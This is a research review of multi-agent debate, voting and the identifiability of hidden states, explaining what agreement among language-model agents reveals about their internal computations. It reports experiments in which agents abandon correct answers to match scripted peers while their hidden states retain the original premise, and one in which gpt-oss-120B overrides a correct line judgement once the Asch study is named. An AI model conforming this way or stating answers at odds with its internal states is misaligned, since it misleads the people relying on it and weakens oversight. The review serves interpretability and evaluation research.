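# What agreement among language-model agents shows about their internal states

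## Agents, their answers and their hidden states

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In research on groups of models, an agent is a language model run with its own instructions, context and conversation history. Developers put several agents on one problem in the hope that the group will catch mistakes that a single run would miss. They usually judge the group by its stated answers, meaning the final answers that the agents write and that a vote or an agreement rate counts. Quite different computations can produce the same written answer, so three agents that all write "A" may have reached it in different ways. Working out how much agreement in the answers reveals about agreement in the computation requires both mathematics and experiments.

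Much of the relevant work concerns multi-agent debate, in which agents answer separately, read one another's responses and answer again over several rounds. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies of it that appeared between 2023 and mid-2025, and counted 151 distinct designs. Of these, 43.7% ran only on closed-weight models. Outside researchers can study the text such models produce and sometimes the probabilities behind it, but not the hidden states.

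### From context to stated answer

The context is everything the model has to work with at a given moment: its instructions, the question and any earlier conversation. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe what happens next in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings information into a token's vector from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms every vector separately. Both steps add their result to what was already there:

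new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector at a given layer and word position is a hidden state, also called an activation. Because each layer adds its update to the vector, what an early layer adds can still be there many layers later, even if no later layer uses it.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*. For a multiple-choice question, the answer probabilities are the probabilities of the option letters. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured them in *Who Convinced Whom?* by adding the opening of a final-answer line to an agent's context and recording the probability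 of each letter at that point. The results depend on how much the agent has already written. If it has written three paragraphs in favour of A, then A may be far more probable than it was before the first word, because those paragraphs are now part of the context.

A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the context, and the model repeats the computation for the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Temperature divides the scores before softmax. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1; a temperature of 0.5 raises them to 16 to 1, and a temperature of 2 lowers them to 2 to 1. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.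 Batra and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, so a token with a probability of 0.95 is always chosen.

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish four places where a researcher can look for a model's uncertainty: the updates that the layers write, the hidden states, the token probabilities and the meanings of the finished answers. They rank these by how much information each carries, with the updates at the top. Information is lost along the way because different hidden states can give the option letters the same probabilities, very different probabilities can leave the same letter most likely, and different texts, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", can have the same meaning.

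Their illustration comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model. On a maths question, its sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, while the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, yet all the answers took the same stance. Two queries prove little, but they show that measuring a model's internals is not always better than comparing its answers, because a spread in token probabilities may reflect only differences in wording.

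### What separates two copies of one model

In 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, all agents in a debate ran on the same base model. These agents share every parameter. Given the same context, they compute the same hidden states and probabilities, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, and under greedy decoding they would write the same text.

Copies of a model can differ only because of their instructions, their context or the random draws. Designers can give each copy its own persona in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, but more than half of the surveyed designs (53.6%) specify no persona. If such agents also receive identical prompts, their first answers differ only by chance, so the first votes of three agents are statistically equivalent to three samples from one model. Once a random draw differs, the agents'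 contexts differ by a token, and their hidden states differ from that token on.

In the usual debate protocol, each copy of the model sees its own previous response, marked as its own, next to those of its peers. Batra and colleagues tested how much this label matters by swapping the text of the agent's response with that of a peer's, leaving the wording of both unchanged. Labelling an answer as the agent's own raised its log-odds against the rival answer by 0.75 to 1.30 across three models, which roughly doubles the odds at the low end and nearly quadruples them at the high end. Moving the text to another place in the prompt shifted the log-odds by about 0.03 at most. Two copies that have read the same responses can therefore still favour different answers, because each sees a different response labelled as its own.

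### Voting and debate, step by step

A majority vote counts how often each final answer occurs across the responses and returns the most frequent one. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not necessarily more than half. The method also works with repeated samples from a single model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and chose the most common answer. All four models tested did better on arithmetic this way than with a single chain. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains the gain by assuming that several sound lines of reasoning lead to the one correct answer, while faulty ones tend to lead to different wrong answers. If enough faulty lines lead to the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer, and the tally looks the same as it would for a correct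 one.

In debate, agents communicate after giving their first answers and before the answers are counted. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential version. Each agent first solves the problem alone. The software then pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's context and asks for an updated response. One version of the prompt asks the agent to use the others' opinions "as additional advice". That makes one round, which the designer can repeat any number of times.

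In one of their examples, two agents must work out how many gems a chest holds if it contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent reached 225 by guessing. The second computed 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gave the correct total of 595. After reading this solution, the first agent adopted the figure of 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. A round later it wrote that it agreed with its peer, and both gave 595. The first agent's final message repeats its peer's figures without showing its own working, so a reader cannot tell whether it would now solve the problem correctly or has only copied the result.

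*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) defines the procedure as follows. Let *x* be the question and *y*(*i*, *t*) the response of agent *i* in round *t*. In round 0, each agent draws *y*(*i*, 0) from *x* alone. In every later round, agent *i* draws *y*(*i*, *t*) from *x* and the responses from round *t* − 1 that it can see, including its own. All agents update at the same time, and a vote over the final responses gives the group's answer. With zero rounds of debate this is plain voting, so researchers can compare debate and voting directly.

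The wider field mostly follows the same pattern. In 72.2% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey, every agent can read every other agent's messages, and 86.1% of the designs pass messages on word for word. Of the 97 designs with an explicit rule for the final decision, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% have the agents continue until they are unanimous or reach a maximum number of rounds.

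A debating agent also gets several attempts at the question, and it can change its answer on a second attempt without any input from peers. To separate the effect of retrying from that of peer messages, Batra and colleagues ran a reflection control, in which three copies of one model revised their answers to the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. Any additional effect of debate comes from the peer messages.

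### Two kinds of latent disagreement

Suppose three agents all answer A to a question with two options, A and B. Just before answering, the first gives A a probability of 0.95, the second 0.55 and the third 0.52. Under greedy decoding the vote will be unanimous every time, even though the second and third agents consider A and B almost equally likely. Under plain sampling at a temperature of 1, those two would each answer B in nearly half of all runs.

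Latent disagreement is a difference in answer probabilities, reasons or hidden states that identical stated answers do not show. In the example, the disagreement is between agents that reach the same conclusion but differ in how strongly their computations favour it. Each agent may still be behaving normally. An agent that gives A a probability of 0.52 and states A has stated its most probable answer.

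Disagreement can also occur within one agent, between what it states and what it represents. Ni and Zou (2026) tested for this in *Silent Dissent*. In their experiment, an agent completes a statement about the capital of the country that is home to the Sagrada Familia, and answers Madrid. Scripted peers then all insist on Rome. Nobody mentions Spain, but the correct answer depends on it. If the agent now says Rome while its hidden state still encodes "Spain", its statement conflicts with its internal state. Ni and Zou found such retained premises in agents that had given in to their peers. *Latent Debate* (2025) extends the idea to a single model, describing its true-or-false decision as the result of agreements and disagreements among its internal signals. This description reproduces the model's decisions closely, but not significantly better than simpler layer-by-layer readings do, so the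 inner "debate" is better treated as one useful description among several.

The two kinds can occur separately. For example, three agents might each give A a probability of 0.95 and each have the same unstated premise that favours B. A researcher who compared the agents with one another would find agreement at every level and miss that each agent's computation contains a premise that conflicts with its answer.

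### Public compliance and private acceptance

Psychologists have long studied the gap between what a group member says and what they would otherwise conclude. In 1951 Solomon Asch sat one real participant in a row with seven actors and asked each in turn to judge the length of lines. On the critical trials, the actors all gave the same plainly wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that the participants' error rate was 2.8% against one opponent, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, after which further opponents added little. When one ally broke the unanimity by giving the correct answer, conformity fell from about 32% to about 5.5%, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

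A participant who names the wrong line may have come to doubt their own eyes, or may see the lines correctly but prefer not to stand out. Social psychologists of the 1950s, including Herbert Kelman, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, distinguished public compliance, a change in what a person says, from private acceptance, a change in what the person thinks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) connects these with two kinds of influence. Normative influence comes from wanting to be accepted and is strongest when people are being observed. Informational influence comes from wanting to be right, which leads people to treat others' judgements as evidence and may change what they believe.

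Recent studies of agents borrow this vocabulary, and some of its terms fit language models better than others. Conformity can mean that an agent gives up its earlier answer for the one its peers state, which researchers can measure from a transcript alone. It also makes sense to distinguish a change in a model's statement from a change in its computation. We can make that distinction without the much bigger assumption that the model has motives such as fear of rejection.

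An experimenter has to decide what counts as an agent's private side. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked a model the same question many times before and after showing it a manufactured consensus, then compared the two distributions of answers. This can reveal a partial shift toward the group that a single answer would hide, but it still measures only the model's outputs. Ni and Zou used hidden states because they can be measured without relying on the stated answer.

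Borrowing Asch's experiment carries a risk, because language models' training data includes descriptions of it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the line task to two Llama models and to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt gave no hint about the source of the task, all three ignored the unanimous wrong majority. When the prompt named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to conform, and its written responses gave the correct line before overriding it with the group's choice. The Llama models did not change. The conformity rate for gpt-oss-120B therefore probably measured recall of a famous study. Its responses looked like compliance without acceptance, but the model was acting out behavior that the experiment's name had cued.

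### Representation, belief and effect on the answer

Ni and Zou call what they read "a represented premise, not a belief". A hidden state represents a proposition if a researcher can recover the proposition's content from the state's numbers. This doesn't show whether the model treats the content as true, as false, as a supposition or as a topic that the question brings up. For example, the words "Sagrada Familia" may be enough to bring up Spain, whatever the model answers.

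Before the main experiment, the researchers confirmed that their method could detect a wrong country when a moderator asked the agent merely to assume it, so detecting a premise this way does not show that the agent believes it. In agents that gave in to their peers, the method also found, on average, both the original premise and the one associated with the peers' answer. A person who firmly believed one of these would reject the other. A belief also ordinarily guides what its holder says and does across many situations, which a reading at one position in one conversation cannot establish.

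A property that researchers can read from a hidden state does not necessarily affect the answer. They usually read it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. A probe succeeds if the property leaves any consistent trace in the vector, but the layers that compute the answer may make little use of that trace. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public. They could tell the two descriptions apart from the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B with an AUROC of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet changing the peer's status moved the log-odds of the answer by only 0.08, while changing its stated track record from poor to strong moved them by 0.56.

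To find out whether a trace affects the answer, a researcher has to change the hidden state during a run and see whether the answer changes. Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their hidden states toward the original premise. In two Qwen models, this brought the original answer back in a fair share of cases. It had no effect in Gemma-4-E4B, even though the premise was about as readable there as in the larger Qwen model and pushing toward the original answer worked well. Gemma may still use the premise in a way that a push in one direction, at one position and one layer at a time, misses.

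## What mathematics says about inferring internal states from outputs

### What a run of identical answers establishes

Suppose a researcher puts one question to a model *n* times, starting from the same context each time, and every answer is A. Let *p* be the probability that a single run gives any other answer. The runs are independent, so the chance of seeing no other answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

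(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model gives the same answer in three independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it answers differently is 63%. The bound falls to 26% after ten identical answers, 9.5% after thirty and below 1% after 299. Agreement among three copies of a model before any debate is therefore compatible with the model answering differently in more than half of its runs.

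The formula assumes that the researcher specified A before sampling. If any unanimous answer counts, three runs are even weaker evidence, because a model that picks at random among three answers will give the same answer all three times in one case out of nine. The bound also depends on the decoding rule. Thirty runs under greedy decoding carry no more information than one, and top-p sampling can exclude other answers no matter how many times the researcher samples.

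The bound fails once agents have read one another's answers, because those answers are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the first agent answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and two others copy its answer. All three agree every time, yet 40% of debates end in B. Their three answers give no more information than one draw, for which the upper bound is 95%. In the protocol where all agents update at once, the agents draw independently given the previous round's responses, but each draws from its own distribution, conditioned on those responses. Unanimity in that round is evidence about what the agents answer after reading that transcript, and much weaker evidence about what they would have answered alone. Even without communication, a unanimous vote can be wrong if the agents' errors are correlated.

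### When two models have exactly the same output distribution

Unlimited sampling would reveal the full distribution of outputs, but not directly the hidden states behind it. Identifiability theory is the study of which features of a model its output distribution determines. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply it to models of this form:

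*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*)) / Σ exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*′))

For a language model, *x* is the context and *y* is a possible next token. The embedding **f**(*x*) is the final hidden state, and the unembedding **g**(*y*) is a vector the model stores for token *y*. Their dot product is the token's score before the softmax. GPT-style language models and many image classifiers have this form.

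Two models can have different vectors and the same probabilities. If one model's embeddings are twice as long as the other's and its unembeddings are half as long, every score is the same. A rotation, a stretch or any other invertible linear map of the embeddings also leaves the scores unchanged if the unembeddings change to compensate. By the linear identifiability theorem, which Nielsen and colleagues adapt from earlier work, models with the same probabilities can differ only in these ways if one condition holds.

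That condition, diversity, requires *M* + 1 tokens whose unembeddings differ from one another in *M* linearly independent directions, and *M* + 1 contexts whose embeddings do the same, where *M* is the number of coordinates in each vector. This means that neither set of vectors lies entirely in a flat slice of the space with fewer than *M* dimensions. GPT-2 should meet the condition easily, since it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer coordinates.

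The proof is short. Take two models, **f**, **g** and **f**′, **g**′, with equal probabilities for every context and token. Take logarithms, then subtract the log-probability of a reference token *y*₀. The denominators cancel, which leaves

**f**(*x*)·[**g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀)] = **f**′(*x*)·[**g**′(*y*) − **g**′(*y*₀)]

This equation holds for each of *M* suitable tokens, which in matrix form gives **L**ᵀ**f**(*x*) = **L**′ᵀ**f**′(*x*), where the columns of **L** are the differences between unembeddings. Diversity makes **L** invertible, so **f**(*x*) = **A** **f**′(*x*), with the same matrix **A** for every context. So for any linear probe that predicts a property from one model's final states, there is an equally accurate linear probe for the other model.

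In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) dropped the diversity condition and allowed the two models' vectors to have different numbers of dimensions. The output distribution then determines only the part of the hidden state that affects the scores. Any component orthogonal to every difference between unembeddings can vary without changing any probability.

All this assumes that the models assign matching probabilities to every token in every context, which is far more than a final answer reveals. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) includes a proof that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser task derived from it, but similarity on the coarser task does not guarantee similarity on the detailed one. Two models that choose the same option letter may have discarded different information that was not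 needed to choose it.

### Nearly equal distributions, very different representations

Separately trained models never have exactly equal distributions, so the practical question is whether nearly equal distributions imply nearly equivalent representations. The standard measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*)/*p*′(*y*)], averaged over inputs. It weights each token's log ratio by *p*(*y*), so improbable tokens contribute very little.

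For example, suppose two models each give A a probability of 0.998. The first gives B 0.0015 and C 0.0005, and the second gives B 0.0005 and C 0.0015. The KL divergence between them is only about 0.001, although they rank B and C in opposite orders. If B and C were both a hundred times less likely, the divergence would fall to about 0.00001 and the rankings would still be opposite.

Nielsen and colleagues turned this weakness into a proof that models with arbitrarily small KL divergence can have representations that no linear map relates. Their construction goes as follows:

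1. Give every unembedding the same length ρ, and let each input's embedding point more nearly towards its own label's unembedding than towards any other. The embeddings then form one cluster per label.
2. Build a second model by exchanging the positions of some unembeddings. Move each affected cluster along with its label, so that every embedding keeps its length and its angle to the correct unembedding.
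3. Increase ρ in both models while leaving the embeddings where they are. In both, the probability of each input's top label approaches 1, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

The clusters now have different neighbours in the two models, so two inputs on either side of a border between clusters can have almost identical embeddings in the first model and be far apart in the second. A linear map cannot separate them like this, because it sends nearby points to nearby points.

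When the researchers simulated such pairs, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001. The same construction yields two classifiers that both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss, even though their representations have unrelated geometry. The proof establishes that low KL divergence does not guarantee similar representations, but because these models are hand-built, it does not show how often ordinary training produces such pairs.

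To look for trained networks with nearly identical output distributions but different representations, researchers trained image classifiers several times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using embeddings of only two coordinates. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. These two networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean canonical correlation of 0.55, which is good evidence that training can rearrange clusters without hurting performance. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, too large for their distributions to count as nearly identical. Two coordinates force ten clusters into a ring, where the order of neighbours matters more than it would in a space with thousands of dimensions.

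### Distances that do limit the difference

Nielsen and colleagues get a guarantee by comparing log-probabilities without weighting them by probability. On a logarithmic scale, a change from 0.0015 to 0.0005 counts as much as one from 0.15 to 0.05. Their log-likelihood variance distance first scales each model's log-probabilities for a token by how much that token's log-odds against a reference token vary across inputs. It then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled log-probabilities varies across inputs. A second calculation does the same across tokens for fixed inputs. The distance is the largest of the resulting values, together with two terms with small weights that make it a metric.

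If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale from 0 (a match up to rotation and rescaling) to 1. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2*M). For two coordinates (M = 2), that threshold is 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair's distance, about 1.55, is far above it. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a common size in language models, the threshold would be about 0.00012.

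Even where the bound guarantees nothing, the distance may still indicate how similar networks' representations are. The researchers trained small networks to classify synthetic points on a plane, labelled by angle. They trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks were closer to one another in distribution, varied less and had more similar representations. Representational dissimilarity and distance rose and fell together, even outside the range the bound covers.

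A follow-up by most of the same researchers replaces this distance with a simpler one. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, take the two models' vectors of scores, or logits, centre each at zero and compute the root-mean-square distance between them. In the example with tokens A, B and C, this distance is about 1.55, and it stays there when B and C become a hundred times less likely. Their guarantee for embeddings with *m* coordinates is

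mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (*m*μ)

where μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the *m* directions in which they vary. If some part of the representation barely moves the logits, μ is tiny and the guarantee is weak.

They also worked out a similar guarantee for KL divergence, which holds if neither model ever gives any token a probability below τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/128,000, so the multiplier is at least 70 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared logit distance of about 7,000.

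Their most informative experiment used distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The teacher classified synthetic bird images into 33 classes. A linear probe could identify which of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, each image had from the teacher's embeddings. The researchers trained some students to minimise KL divergence from the teacher and others to minimise differences in logits.

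| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of attribute probe | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing at random would score 0.03 on the attributes, so the first student kept the teacher's class accuracy but lost almost everything else that a linear probe could read. This is strong evidence that matching labels does not preserve internal structure. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence, because the students trained on logits also came closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the student trained to minimise that divergence. Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. They also acknowledge reports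 of linear similarity between networks trained in the ordinary way. Something other than low KL divergence, perhaps the early phase of training, would have to explain that similarity.

### Copies of one model

These theorems compare two different models over all inputs. Copies of one model share **f** and **g**, so the useful comparison for them is between two contexts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in that model.

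The proof of linear identifiability handles one context at a time, so its main step also applies when one model reads two different contexts. If the model gives every token the same probability after *x*₁ as after *x*₂, then **L**ᵀ**f**(*x*₁) = **L**ᵀ**f**(*x*₂). Both sides contain the same **L**, so inverting **L**ᵀ gives **f**(*x*₁) = **f**(*x*₂). If two copies of a model gave equal distributions at one position, their final states there would therefore be identical, not just related by a linear map.

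In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost surely lead to different final hidden states at the last token. The distance between the two states is an analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different states. Random initialisation misses a set of no volume with probability 1, and they show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps does not move the parameters into it.

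They also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none in six models. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Coarse rounding can cause collisions, however. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports none in Llama-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

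Two copies whose contexts differ, even by one word in a system prompt, therefore almost surely differ in their hidden states and, at least slightly, in their token probabilities. A difference between hidden states is thus not by itself evidence of latent disagreement, and a researcher has to specify which difference would count. Likewise, finding a peer's argument in an agent's hidden states may show only that the agent's context contains it. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 of their 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small without an error, using the hidden states from all positions of one layer.

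Approximate agreement is the realistic case, and how much it reveals depends on how much of the output the researcher has. Take a question with four options and a final hidden state of 4,096 numbers:

- Under greedy decoding, if two agents both answer A, then in each of them A's score exceeds those of B, C and D. That puts three inequalities on each final state. Sampled answers do not guarantee even these.
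- If the relative probabilities of the four letters are the same in both agents, their states satisfy three shared equations. At least 4,093 dimensions remain in which the states can differ without affecting the choice among the letters.
- If the logits for the whole vocabulary are close, the final states are close too. The distance between them is at most the logit distance divided by the smallest singular value of the centred unembedding matrix, which is the factor by which the matrix scales the direction it affects least.

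The KL counterexample does not apply directly to copies of one model, because it gives the second model different unembeddings, but the underlying problem remains. Two agents can both give A a probability of 0.998 and rank the remaining tokens in opposite orders, so that the KL divergence is tiny but their final states clearly differ. Measures that use full answer probabilities capture some of this difference, but those restricted to the option letters leave out the rest of the vocabulary. Groups that mix different models fit the original theorems better, as long as the models share a vocabulary.

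### Earlier layers

Everything so far concerns the final hidden state at the position where the model chooses a token. A premise that an agent holds but does not state may be readable only in an intermediate layer or at an earlier word. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem, and results from simpler networks are mixed.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two linear layers, which compute **W**₂**W**₁*x*. For any invertible matrix **Q**, replacing **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹ changes the hidden layer but not the output. In a task that placed items in a hierarchy, they chose weights for which the items' hidden vectors traced the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights ruled out such solutions and forced the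 hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, but requiring good generalisation or robustness to noisy inputs did not. If training favours networks that tolerate small changes to their weights, real hidden layers may be less arbitrary than the one in this example.

The outputs of nonlinear networks can reveal more about their parameters. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU network computes a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, and the creases carry information about individual neurons. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved that whenever the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a whole region of parameter settings where the function determines the parameters of every layer, apart from the order and scale of the neurons. Outside that region, they found networks with no removable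 neurons whose parameters can still vary without changing the function. The result requires exact knowledge of the function and does not cover transformers.

Both papers consider models whose weights may differ. For copies of one model, the question is how much of a difference in a middle layer survives the later layers. Some steps erase differences. For instance, many models normalise the last vector before computing scores, so two vectors that differ only in length before that step give practically the same probabilities. Other differences may survive and still have almost no effect on the answer. None of these theorems rules out that one agent could answer "Rome" with "Spain" readable in a middle layer, while another gives "Rome" nearly the same probability with no such trace.

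## Repeated samples and voting panels

Researchers get most evidence about agreement by sampling one model many times, or asking several models the same question, and counting how often the final answers match. When copies of one model start a debate with identical prompts, their first votes are also repeated samples from that model.

### From majority votes to semantic entropy

Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over repeated samples, was first used to raise accuracy. Developers have since also used the vote count as a measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes systems that use the share of samples that agree to decide whether to accept an answer, pass the question to a more expensive model, or decline to answer.

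Whether the vote finds the right answer depends on how the errors spread. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express this as a "truth margin":

Δ = *p* − κ(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability of the correct answer, and κ is the share of wrong answers that match the most common one. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of its runs. If κ is 0.5, the most common wrong answer gets 30% of the votes, and the correct answer wins given enough samples. If κ is 0.9, the most common wrong answer gets 54% and wins. Extra samples make either result more certain but cannot change the sign of Δ.

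*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives a matching result for confidence. If the leading wrong answer never gets more than 1/*L* of the total probability of wrong answers, then long-run agreement above 1/*L* guarantees that the majority is right. When errors are spread evenly over three answers, agreement above one third is enough. When all the errors fall on one answer, *L* is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees that the majority is right. Among the questions where the majority was wrong, the median *L* was only 1.33 to 1.50 across models. Estimating *L* also requires questions with known answers.

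Counting identical answers works for option letters, but in free text two different wordings can have the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups the samples by meaning. Two responses belong to the same group if each entails the other. In its simplest form the measure is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in group *c*. Ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Users of the method treat a low value as a sign that the answer is reliable.

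### When agreement goes with accuracy

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) applied the idea to actions as well as answers. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document or finish with an answer. Mehta ran it ten times on each of 200 multi-step questions with each of four models. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model. The models were right 82–87% of the time on questions with at most two different sequences, and 41–65% of the time on questions with four or more.

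Easy questions could explain much of this gap, since they tend to produce both a stable route and a correct answer. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by the average accuracy of all four models. Among the 132 easiest, the gap shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 11.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Consistency therefore helps predict accuracy even after accounting for difficulty in three of the models, but only slightly in two of those. The adjustment may be too strict, because the difficulty score includes the accuracy of the model being studied.

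On the 36 hardest questions, models with stable behaviour were usually wrong. In 52 of the 61 cases where a model used at most two sequences, the scoring rule marked its answer wrong. An annotator judged about 30% of those 52 answers to be correct but worded differently from the reference, so most were still real mistakes.

Agreement is also informative in newer models. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They made up to ten kinds of changes to each question, with three variants of each kind, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. By their counts, 5.8% of answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 were wrong, compared with 33.7% of the rest.

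These results support using agreement to decide which answers to trust, but they give less support to using a vote to correct answers. In Mehta's experiment, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. The same filter raised Gemini's accuracy by about one point.

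In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) tested a small model that carried out household tasks in a text environment. A check that repeated each decision with reworded prompts separated successful from failed episodes with an AUROC of 0.99. But the agent completed the same 11 of 30 tasks with the check as without it, and needed about 4.6 times as many model calls.

### Errors that every sample repeats

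Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this approach misses. They define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives under greedy decoding and repeats, in the same or different words, in all *k* random samples. They class all other wrong answers as inconsistent errors. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5.

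This classification depends on the sampling settings. If a model at a temperature of 1 gives a one-word wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a single alternative with probability 0.1, all 15 samples will repeat the wrong answer 21% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.988, and all 15 samples will then repeat it 83% of the time. Even when all 15 samples match, the model could still answer differently in up to 18% of runs, at 95% confidence.

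The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested how well different methods distinguished wrong answers from right ones in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set for each kind of error, with equal numbers of wrong answers. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across the four models and two question sets.

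| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false rating | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on two models, same question set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |
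| Probes on two models, other question set | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy's performance fell to about chance. This was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors whose samples did not vary, and semantic entropy measures only variation. The other methods' decline is more informative because selecting errors this way did not guarantee it.

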